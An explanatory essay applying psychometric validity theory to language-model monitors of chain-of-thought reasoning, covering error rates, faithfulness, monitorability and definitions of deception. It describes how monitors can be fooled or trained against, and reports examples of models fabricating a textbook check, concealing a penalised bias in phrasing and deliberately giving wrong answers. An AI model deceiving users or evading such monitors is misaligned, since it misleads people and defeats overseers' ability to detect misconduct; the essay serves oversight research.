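# Construct Validity for Automated Monitors of Model Reasoning

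## What a reasoning monitor is, and why its validity is in question

A reasoning monitor is an automated system that reads the text another AI model writes while working on a task and judges, for example, whether the model cheated on a coding test or deceived a user. The monitor is usually a large language model itself, because there is too much text for people to read. Validity, as defined in educational testing, is the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation and use of a score. If a developer describes a monitor as a deception detector, the validity of that description depends on whether the monitor flags deception itself or something that often accompanies it, such as an evasive tone or a wrong answer.

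A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before giving an answer or taking an action. Wei and colleagues coined the term in 2022. A reasoning trace is the recorded chain of thought from a single run. At first, users obtained this text by prompting a model to think out loud. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write it at length before they answer, largely by rewarding good final answers without rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought itself.

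*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, explains why a model's written reasoning may reveal what the model is doing. Hard tasks force the model to write out its reasoning. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack allows has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, models often write out their considerations anyway, but this is only a propensity, and later training could remove it. Deferring to an expert's opinion takes very little computation, so a monitor that looks for that kind of influence probably depends on this propensity alone.

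### How a monitor reaches a verdict

Suppose a model receives a multiple-choice question with a hint that a professor favours answer B. It writes a few hundred words of reasoning and answers B. A monitor has to determine whether the model used the hint.

The developer first chooses the monitor's input, which includes the question with the remark, the trace and perhaps the final answer. An instruction describes what to look for, such as any sign that the professor's opinion influenced the choice. The monitor returns a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. If this trace scores 80 out of 100 and the threshold is 70, it gets a flag. Korbak and colleagues write that the developer's system can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review.

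Small changes to this set-up can change what the monitor measures. A monitor instructed to look for any mention of the professor will flag a trace that mentions the professor only to disagree, but miss one that contains a suspiciously easy argument for B and no mention of the professor.

A step grader, also called a process reward model, scores every step of the trace separately. It might give 0.9 to a correctly recalled definition and 0.2 to a line such as "a professor would know, so B". Step graders mostly assess whether steps are sound, and developers can use them in training to reward good steps as well as good answers. Korbak and colleagues warn that this kind of training, called process supervision, might make the written reasoning a less faithful record of how the model decides, though it could also make the reasoning safer.

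### Ground truth and error rates

The monitor's target property here is whether the model used the hint, which nobody can observe directly. To score the monitor, an evaluator needs ground truth, meaning labels from a source other than the monitor that settle whether the property is present. In the professor case, such labels are hard to get for any single trace because the model might have answered B without the hint.

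Evaluators get round this by running the same question many times, with and without the remark. Say the model answers B in 20% of runs without the remark and in 80% of runs with it. The difference of 60 points is the total effect of the hint, and dividing it by the 80% gives

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.20}{0.80} = 0.75$$

The hint therefore accounts for at least three quarters of the B answers in the hinted runs, but the calculation does not identify which ones. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) takes this fraction as the minimum that a useful monitor should flag. This test checks only how many B answers the monitor flags, so a monitor could pass even if it flagged the wrong traces.

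Two rates describe a monitor's errors. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Some papers instead report the true-negative rate, or specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Lowering the monitor's threshold can raise either rate but never lower it, so a high true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate. In one setting in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), nudging the model explicitly instead of implicitly raised the monitor's true-positive rate by 11 points. A combined score that also counts false alarms rose only from 0.486 to 0.496, because extra false alarms offset almost all of the gain.

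A monitor's false-positive rate matters more when the conduct it looks for is rare. If 100 of 10,000 traces contain real cheating, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 90 traces with cheating and 495 without, so about 85% of its flags would be false. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the same traces.

### Consistency without validity

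Reliability is the consistency of a score over repetitions, prompts or raters. A monitor that never flags anything is perfectly reliable, because it returns the same verdict every time, however the developer words the instruction, but it is useless. Reliability is still worth checking, since a verdict that changes between runs on the same trace cannot closely reflect what the trace contains. However, high reliability does not show that a monitor is valid.

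Agreement among several judges has the same weakness. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three OpenAI models assess other models' security analyses of code. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. In one analysis, a model claimed that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory and then write past the end of it. All three jurors accepted this, but human reviewers rejected it because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the reserved space is enough.

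The jury's labels matched the human labels in 42% of the 59 test cases from that model. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched in 53%. When judging only whether an analysis was correct, the jury did slightly better than its baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues also ran a test much like the professor example. They gave DeepSeek-14B, a small open-weight reasoning model, factual questions with and without a remark that an expert endorsed a specific wrong option. On one question about Pope Urban II, the model answered correctly until the prompt attributed a wrong option to a "Stanford professor". GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, then had to separate 11 cases in which the remark had changed the answer from 11 in which it had not, and it classified all 22 correctly.

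A rule that ignored the reasoning and checked only whether the final answer was correct would also have scored 22 out of 22. The model gave the hinted answer in every case where the hint changed its answer, and the correct answer in every other case. GPT-5.4 had received the correct answer along with the trace, so it could have worked this way. The result supports using this monitor to identify swayed answers in similar cases, but not the claim that it detects hint use by reading the reasoning. A developer would need that ability when no one has the correct answer.

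### Faithfulness and monitorability

A monitor can also fail because the trace misdescribes what happened in the model. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) define faithfulness as whether the chain of thought accurately reflects the model's true internal process, and monitorability as whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to determine if the model is taking dangerous actions. They argue that faithfulness can't be measured directly because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, to include whatever an observer can learn from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence. The narrower definition is the relevant one for a monitor that reads traces.

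A trace can be faithful or monitorable without being both. Suppose the trace presents the professor's view as a tie-breaker, when it actually overrode a strong case for C. The description is wrong, but any competent reader can see that the hint played a part. A trace might also record every consideration accurately, but in terms so specialised that the monitor misses the one that matters. Researchers have often used tests of faithfulness to assess monitorability. Korbak and colleagues call these tests a proxy and note that they typically cover only simple question answering.

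Monitorability also depends on who is reading. Emmons and colleagues tried to isolate the trace's contribution by having a language model rate traces from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a human can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output). On difficult tasks that they had solved, five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged above 95% of the maximum on both. These scores are encouraging about the traces, but they do not show whether a particular monitor would notice misconduct in one.

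Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put the reader's part into mathematics. They compare a real monitor with an ideal one, which knows exactly how the model gets from a trace to an output and exactly which outputs have the target property. The real monitor only approximates both. Its information gap is the error in predicting the output from the trace, and its elicitation error is the error in judging the property once the output is known. Measuring each as a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another), they show that

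$$\text{accuracy lost} \le \sqrt{2\,(\text{information gap} + \text{elicitation error})}$$

This is an upper bound, and the actual loss may be much smaller. A second result limits even an ideal monitor. Reading the trace $Z$ along with the prompt $X$ can improve accuracy in predicting the property $Y$, compared with reading the prompt alone, by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z \mid X)}$, where $I(Y;Z \mid X)$ is the information that the trace carries about the property beyond what the prompt gives.

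The mathematics assumes that the monitored property depends only on the prompt and the output. This holds for code that bypasses its tests but not for hint use, because the output is the same B whether the professor's hint led the model to it or the model would have reached it anyway. The distinction between a poor trace and a monitor that reads it poorly still applies to hint use.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger part for present models, because these models have little ability to hide meanings in their text. The security study is consistent with this. A second human expert, given exactly the jury's inputs, agreed moderately with the first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's kappa with either expert was about 0.15, so much of its shortfall seems to come from the jury itself rather than from its inputs.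 A developer can therefore report higher monitorability by switching to a better monitor, without any change in the traces.

### Reliance on monitors

According to a history from Stanford AI Lab, reasoning monitoring was first demonstrated in November 2023, when Naihin and colleagues monitored the written "thoughts" and actions of an agent called AutoGPT, and it reached production in 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by December 2026 it was typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic: probes of the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response.

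OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. It also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable, though it acknowledges that this conclusion is based on imperfect proxies. Drawing on AISI's pre-deployment tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

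Monitors are used to measure how often a behavior occurs as well as to flag it. AISI used one to count how often models tried to cheat in its evaluations. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and checked it against cheating that people had identified by hand. They advised readers to treat the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. The counts are lower bounds only if the remaining false positives are fewer than the misses, so this interpretation needs evidence about both kinds of error.

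Korbak and colleagues, who favour monitoring, wrote that knowing a monitor's accuracy is not enough to determine whether it will prevent harm. A high false-positive rate may be tolerable if the system can easily ask the model for another response, but much less so if every flag takes an hour of an engineer's time. They add that most of the risk may lie in situations where a human attacker or a misaligned model is trying to evade the monitor, and they suggest having a red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguard, test it under those conditions. Neither the 22 professor cases nor the legibility and coverage ratings involved such an opponent. Emmons and colleagues offer the ratings as a complement to adversarial testing.

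## What educational testing means by validity

For about a century, educational and psychological testers have tried to measure traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability, from people's answers alone. Monitoring a model's reasoning poses the same problem, and most of the testers' theory applies if we treat the monitored model as the examinee, its reasoning trace as the examinee's written answer, and the monitor as the scorer.

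Early testers often defined validity as the correlation between a test score and some outside criterion. This definition works when the tester cares only about the criterion. For example, an employer who wants a test to predict sales can check the scores against sales. The definition works less well for a trait such as rigidity of character, where the only available criterion may be a psychiatrist's rating, and the psychiatrist has also seen only a sample of the patient's behaviour.

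### Constructs and the laws around them

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out what testers should do when no criterion is good enough to validate a test against. They defined a construct as an attribute that the tester postulates and expects test performance to reflect. A construct gets its meaning from a system of laws, called a nomological network, that connects it with other constructs and with things people can observe. For example, one law about anxiety might be that anxious people sweat more when they face failure. Some of the laws must involve observable things, because otherwise no result could count against the construct.

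They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can object that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The tester then looks for results that would differ depending on which interpretation is right. The scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career goals, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

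A monitor for cheating on coding tasks is open to the same kind of objection. If models tend to cheat after several failed attempts, a monitor could do well by detecting the failures instead of the cheating. Such a monitor would also flag honest traces that contain many failed attempts, so the developer can collect some of those traces and check whether the monitor flags them.

Suppose a developer predicts that a monitor will raise more flags on tasks that no model can solve honestly, but the number of flags does not rise. Cronbach and Meehl's analysis allows three explanations: the monitor may not measure cheating, the theory that impossible tasks provoke cheating may be wrong, or the experiment may have been faulty, perhaps because the tasks had an honest solution. The developer can revise the monitor or the theory, but must then test the revision on fresh data. By this rule, the final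 version of AISI's cheating monitor needs to be tested on traces that were not used to revise it.

Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could usually express construct validity, though data can sometimes set bounds on it. Suppose a tester defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share, so at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that draws on creativity, the relevant proportion lies between 36%, a tentative lower bound, and 84%. Similarly, if a monitor's deception scores correlated at 0.50 with the length of the trace, a quarter of their variance would be irrelevant, provided that deceptive traces are not actually longer.

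A new measure can also replace the criterion it was first checked against. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their own sense of hot and cold. Later they trusted thermometers over their own sense because the readings were steadier and fitted simpler laws. A developer could likewise check a monitor against human reviewers at first and later trust it over them, but would need similar evidence before blaming the reviewers for a disagreement.

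### Separating the property from the method

Every test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. A questionnaire about honesty, for example, measures honesty but also how people respond to questionnaires, such as by trying to look good. To separate the effects of trait and method, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

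One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Courtesy (classmates) | Honesty (classmates) | Courtesy (word test) | Honesty (word test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy (classmates) | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty (classmates) | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
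| Courtesy (word test) | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty (word test) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The two measures of honesty correlate at only 0.12. The classmates' ratings of honesty correlate at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, almost as high as the ratings' own reliability, so the classmates were probably reporting one general impression of each child. The word test was unreliable, which lowers every correlation with it, but that accounts for only part of the gap. Two measures of the same thing with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.38 could still correlate at up to

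$$\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.38} \approx 0.55$$

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. The first is that measures of one trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, which is convergent evidence. The other three provide discriminant evidence. This correlation should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and also higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar whichever method the tester uses.

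For a monitor, the traits might be deception and carelessness, and the methods might be having a language model read the trace and having people investigate the logs. If the language model's deception scores agree more closely with its own carelessness scores than with the investigators' findings on deception, the deception scores mostly reflect a general impression of the trace.

Agreement between two similar monitors is weak evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between measures of the same trait that use methods as alike as possible, and validity is agreement between measures of that trait that use methods as different as possible. Agreement between two language models given nearly the same instruction is close to the reliability end.

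### Validity as a judgement about interpretation and use

Testers had long treated content, criterion and construct validity as separate kinds, any of which might be enough to validate a test. Messick's *Validity* (1987), which became a standard handbook chapter in 1989, recognised only construct validity, supported by several kinds of evidence. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) applied the term "validity" to the interpretation of scores and the actions based on them, not to the test itself.

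On this view, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a monitor's scores, not to the monitor itself. The same scores might be good enough for choosing which traces a person should read first, but not for concluding that a model is dishonest. Messick calls validation a continuing process, and this applies to monitors because evidence about one model may not hold for its successor.

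He names two threats and expects both in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure leaves out important parts of the construct. A deception monitor that looks only for false statements misses a trace in which the model plans to mislead by omission. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct changes the scores. Wordy mathematics problems lower the marks of poor readers, and students who already know the passage in a reading test get higher marks. A monitor might score a trace that shows misconduct too low because it is in terse notation, and a harmless one too high because it contains the word "cheat".

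Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that an American teachers' council set as a goal. Similarly, an evasive tone is irrelevant if a monitor is meant to detect lies, but it is part of the construct if the monitor is meant to detect a lack of candour.

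Messick also drew up a four-cell matrix that crossed evidence and consequences with interpretation and use. Shepard (2016) calls the matrix a mistake because it led people to separate aspects of validity that belong together. Messick had conceded that the cells overlap. His broader idea, that validity concerns interpretations and uses, became the official view.

### Five sources of evidence, five questions

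The field's main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The latest edition is from 2014. In June 2024 its sponsors named a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). At their 2026 meetings, AERA and NCME were still asking members to comment on proposed changes, including changes to the material on scoring. The new edition may cover automated scorers in more detail. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues) reports that respondents wanted it to address AI and automation.

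The 2014 edition lists five sources of validity evidence. Each leads to a question about a monitor.

| Source of evidence | Example from an algebra test | Question about a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The problems cover the syllabus | Does the monitor's instruction cover every important form of the target property? |
| Response processes | Pupils solve the problems by algebra, not by eliminating options | Does the monitor reach its verdict from the parts of the trace that bear on the property? |
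| Internal structure | Problems on the same skill go together | Do the parts of the score combine as the parts of the property do? |
| Relations to other variables | Scores agree with algebra grades more than with reading scores | Do the scores follow independent evidence of the property more closely than they follow anything else? |
| Consequences | Pupils learn more in the classes that their scores put them in | Does acting on the verdicts help as intended, without harm that comes from measurement errors? |

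Evidence about response processes often comes from asking examinees to think aloud. The *Standards* also apply this kind of evidence to human judges, who should score by the intended criteria. A developer can ask a monitor to explain its verdict, but the explanation is also language model output and may be no more faithful than the trace being judged. Changing the trace and checking whether the verdict changes gives better evidence.

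Internal structure matters most for step graders. A ten-step proof with nine steps scored 0.9 and one scored 0.2 has an average score of 0.83 and a minimum of 0.2. Since one invalid step makes a proof invalid, the minimum reflects whether the proof is valid better than the average does.

Testing specialists still disagree about whether validity includes consequences. The Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* (2022) urges the field to settle the debate and recognise consequences as central. Messick's position is that a bad outcome makes a test invalid only if it comes from something like underrepresentation or irrelevant variance. For example, if a monitor flags mostly Welsh traces because it reads Welsh badly, the harm comes from a validity problem. A developer's decision to shelve a useful model because of accurate flags raises a question of policy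 instead.

Messick does not require every kind of evidence in every case. He requires a convincing argument that the available evidence is enough.

### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, developed a way to build such an argument. The tester first writes out the inferences that lead from a performance to a decision, with the assumptions behind each, and then gathers evidence for the inferences that look weakest. The usual inferences are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

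The monitor scored the trace with the professor's hint at 80. The scoring inference goes from the trace to the 80, and assumes that the monitor applied its instruction correctly. The generalisation inference goes from this one score to the score the developer would expect over repeated runs and reasonable rewordings of the instruction. If rewording moves the score anywhere between 50 and 90, the 80 is mostly due to chance.

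The extrapolation inference goes from the score to the target property, which here is whether the professor's opinion changed the answer. The decision inference goes from that conclusion to an action, such as blocking the response, and depends on the harm from false alarms and misses. Separating the inferences makes it easier to see which ones a given study supports. If a monitor returns the same verdict in 98% of reruns, for example, that is evidence for generalisation but not for extrapolation.

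Kane's 1992 example was a test that placed students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and he examined seven assumptions behind it. Messick noticed that none of them dealt with the total score, which let strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. An argument covers only the assumptions its author thought of, so Messick suggested checking it against a general list of the aspects of validity. The five sources can serve as that list for a monitor.

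The Center for Assessment says Kane's approach has helped people carry out validation more than any other part of modern theory. It also warns that a full network of claims, warrants and backing can overwhelm them, and that neither the *Standards* nor most theorists explain how to weigh the pieces and reach an overall judgement. Kane accepted that developers look mainly for supporting evidence while building a test, but thought they should try harder to find fault with it once it is in use.

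### Borsboom's dissent

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, a test can be valid before anyone has gathered evidence of its validity, and the consequences of using the test do not affect whether it is valid.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) sets out two objections to the older accounts. The first is that a network of laws can give a psychological term a meaning but rarely picks out one real thing for the term to refer to. The second is that once validity includes ethics, consequences and every assumption behind a decision, it becomes hard to say where anyone has established it.

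Under the causal definition, a monitor is not valid if it responds only to a correlate of what it is meant to detect, however well it does on the test set. If GPT-5.4 sorted the expert-hint cases by comparing each answer with the correct one, hint use did not cause its verdicts in the sense the definition requires.

Hint use plausibly meets the first of Borsboom's conditions, since rerunning a question with and without the hint shows that the hint changes answers. The second is harder to test because adding the hint can make a model mention the professor without being swayed. If the monitor's score rises just as much on those traces, mentions of the professor are driving the score. The evaluator therefore has to compare swayed and unswayed runs that all contain the hint.

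For properties such as deception, even the first condition is in dispute. Freiesleben doubts that researchers can yet defend the claim that such high-level attributes exist inside language models. Work on models' internals has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge.

A defender of Kane can reply that a developer rarely needs so strong a claim. The developer can justify saying that flags are worth an engineer's time whether or not deception is a single thing inside the model. A claim to detect an underlying disposition to deceive adds another inference to the argument, and that inference needs its own causal evidence. On this view, Borsboom's conditions apply to that more ambitious interpretation of a score, and other interpretations can be valid without meeting them.

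This reply seems right about the definition of validity, but developers should still ask the causal question. A correlate that works on today's traces can stop working when the task or training changes, and developers want monitors to work on models and tasks they have not tested yet.

### From tests of people to tests of AI

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies validity theory to AI evaluation, starting from the claim that someone wants to make. A claim requires more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. For example, if a system does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the result gives reasonable support to the claim that it can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but much weaker support to the claim that it reasons as well as a human expert. Textbook accuracy is a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly,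 whereas mathematical reasoning is a construct.

They divide validity into content, criterion, construct, external and consequential forms. Unlike Messick, they do not treat the other forms as part of construct validity, partly because a narrow claim satisfies some of them trivially. They also object to discarding an evaluation because it fails to support the most ambitious claim. There might be good evidence that a monitor "flags code that tampers with these tests" and almost none that it "detects deception", and the developer can still use it under the first description.

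This approach assumes that the developer knows what the construct is. Freiesleben thinks AI researchers often don't, and argues that they should draw up a nomological network before writing a test. For reasoning, he starts from a well-supported theory of human abilities, in which narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence make up broad capabilities, and these capabilities correlate through a general factor. He admits that the theory describes humans and that reasoning may relate differently to other capabilities in language models.

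Developers of deception monitors have no comparably established network of laws to draw on. They could begin with a few proposed laws, for example that a deceptive model's answer conflicts with what it worked out in its trace, and that it deceives less when the user can easily check the answer. Each law predicts where the monitor's flags should be common or rare. If the predictions fail, the developer again has to decide whether the monitor or the theory is wrong, which will be hard because the theory is so new.

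The idea of construct validity began in psychology. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even there, few researchers use nomological networks to quantify it, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tries to measure the construct validity of AI benchmarks. Psychologists often use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many scores. On language-model benchmarks, it tends to produce one dominant factor that mostly reflects model size. In Kearns's alternative, a language model's size influences its capabilities, and those capabilities determine its scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this approach fit better than ordinary factor models on measures of fit that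 penalize complexity. It also predicted scores on new kinds of benchmark better than models based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

A developer with scores for deception, sabotage and test tampering could make the same mistake. If all three scores rise together, the common factor might be a general tendency to misbehave, but it might also be the length of the traces or the difficulty of the tasks.

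### Where the analogy strains

If a model keeps no memory between runs, an evaluator can repeat a test thousands of times and change one sentence in the prompt. Few tests of people allow such a clean experiment, because people remember a test they have already taken. But all the runs of one model come from a single examinee. Campbell and Fiske's method assumes an adequate sample of individuals, and the leading models come from a handful of developers who use similar techniques. An evaluator may therefore learn little about the next model from correlations across runs of one model.

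Cronbach and Meehl mention a maze test on which patients did worse after brain surgery, although their scores on ordinary verbal tests did not fall. The maze's designer took this as evidence that the maze was the better measure of the ability to plan. Models can be copied, which allows stronger interventions. A developer can train one copy to have the target property, leave another unchanged and check whether the monitor can distinguish them. However, the trained copy may express the property more crudely than a model that acquired it by accident.

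Retraining a model against a monitor is like coaching a pupil for a test, although retraining can change a model more deeply than coaching can change a pupil. Cronbach and Meehl cite a distinction between coaching that improves both the test score and the pupil's work in school, which counts in the test's favor, and coaching that improves only the score, which shows that the test has poor validity. If a developer trains a model until the monitor stops flagging it, and cheating has fallen as much as the flags have, the monitor still tracks cheating. If only the flags have fallen, the monitor was measuring something the model could change while it went on cheating. To find out which happened, the developer needs a measure of cheating that was not used in the training.

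Finally, the scorer may be closely related to the examinee, or even another copy of it. The nearest case in the older literature is self-rating. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a study in which clinical psychologists were rated on 22 traits by staff, by teammates and by themselves. For assertiveness, staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.71, but self-ratings correlated at only 0.48 with staff ratings and 0.46 with teammate ratings. People tended to rate themselves favourably, which narrowed the range of their scores. The 0.71 is itself somewhat inflated, because the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own.

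A monitor from the same family as the monitored model may have learned from much of the same data and may accept the same bad arguments. Campbell and Fiske wanted testers to use methods that they had no prior reason to think shared a source of error. Models from the same family do not meet that standard, whether they are paired as monitor and monitored model or serve together on a jury. The three jurors in the security study by Li and colleagues all came from one developer, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges would have been.

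## The property to be measured and the problem of labelling it

Ground truth for a deception monitor depends on what "deception" means, and the word can mean at least four things here.

### Four readings of one trace

Suppose a chemistry question comes with the remark that a professor favours B. In its reasoning, the model writes that the professor says B, that its own calculation also gives B, and that the user will feel surer on hearing that a textbook gives the same answer. It then answers B and says it checked a textbook, though it had none. B is correct, and the model also answers B in 98 of 100 reruns without the remark.

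| What "deception" might mean | Does this trace qualify? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The trace mentions the professor and the answer does not | Yes | The text |
| The answer depended on the professor | Almost certainly not | Reruns without the remark |
| The model intended to mislead the user | Apparently | What the model believed and was trying to do |
| The outcome was harmful | No, unless false confidence counts as harm | What happened to the user |

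Another trace could reverse all four verdicts. Suppose the model reaches B through a careless calculation and gets the question wrong, although it nearly always gives the correct answer, C, without the professor's remark. The answer depended on the remark and the user is worse off, but the text never mentions the professor and shows no intention to mislead. A monitor that flags only the first trace classifies both traces correctly if deception means intending to mislead, and both incorrectly if it means hidden dependence.

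Published definitions differ in similar ways. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception without reference to intention, as signals from a system that lead someone to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. Ward and colleagues' definition, as given in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), requires that the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision or action, that the target believes something false, and that the deceiver does not believe it. Under both definitions, a lie that nobody believes is not deception. A monitor that reads a trace before the user sees the answer cannot determine whether the user will believe the answer, so at best it detects attempts at deception.

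*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a purely behavioural definition of deception can help classify risks but is too coarse to explain why a model said something false. A model may repeat a misconception because its training made those words likely, which is different from choosing a falsehood for its effect on the reader. Similarly, the labelling instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) do not treat a wrong answer as proof of deception, nor do they excuse a fabricated justification because the answer is right. The invented textbook could therefore make the first trace deceptive even though B is correct.

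### A judge that answered a different question

A study can go wrong if its claim relies on one definition of a property and its judge applies another. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew a finding for this reason. Three language-model agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. Some teams shared every message, while others exchanged none. GPT-4o-mini checked the agents' outputs against six facts and flagged each fact that an output contradicted. Sharing messages raised the average proportion of flagged facts from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues initially concluded that the error was spreading between agents.

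However, a planner that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" has caught the error. The judge's instruction was to flag any incompatible statement, so it flagged sentences like this one too. Rodrigues then had three models from three other developers or model lines label every fact in 1,832 outputs. The labels separated wrong values that an agent asserted as its own from wrong values that it only attributed to another source. The effect of sharing on all mentions is the sum of its effects on the two kinds:

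$$\underbrace{+0.1996}_{\text{mentioned}} = \underbrace{-0.0208}_{\text{asserted}} + \underbrace{0.2204}_{\text{attributed}}$$

The change in assertions was not distinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs by teammates who had seen the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong destination to someone else and one gave the correct destination.

The three new judges reproduced most of the original effect when Rodrigues counted mentions, so a more capable judge would not have prevented the mistake. A reasoning monitor told to flag any discussion of tampering with tests would likewise flag a model that decides against tampering. A developer comparing two training methods might then prefer the method whose models are less open about temptation.

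No human has checked the new labels, and only ten trials in the re-scored comparison involved shared messages. In a later experiment with 40 trials per group, assertions fell by 0.051 when two Claude judges had to agree and rose by 0.016 when one judge was enough. A small spread of errors therefore remains possible, but nothing close to the original 0.265. Rodrigues could not re-score the runs behind his first preprint because he had saved only the judge's summaries.

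### Why strategic deception is hard to label

A better instruction can separate mention from assertion, but establishing intention requires evidence about what a model believes and wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They focus on it because developers can measure and train away behaviours such as flattery, whereas a strategic deceiver might undermine the measurements.

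One difficulty is telling a strategy from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be fooling its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens doors. Watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical would help to tell which. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that was rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised by a monitor for any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. That could be deliberate concealment or a habit of phrasing, and they think habit is more likely in such a narrow task.

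Role-play also makes it hard to label a response as a lie. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as an agent guarding classified documents under the White House and has the President ask about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure and narrated its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze. MASK's rule counts this as a lie because it contradicts the prompt, but the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users. They acknowledge that asking about a prompt's realism may itself make a model suspicious.

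In another test, the prompt said that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. This looks more like a clumsy refusal than an attempt to deceive, though the model may have been trying to deceive and failed to hide it.

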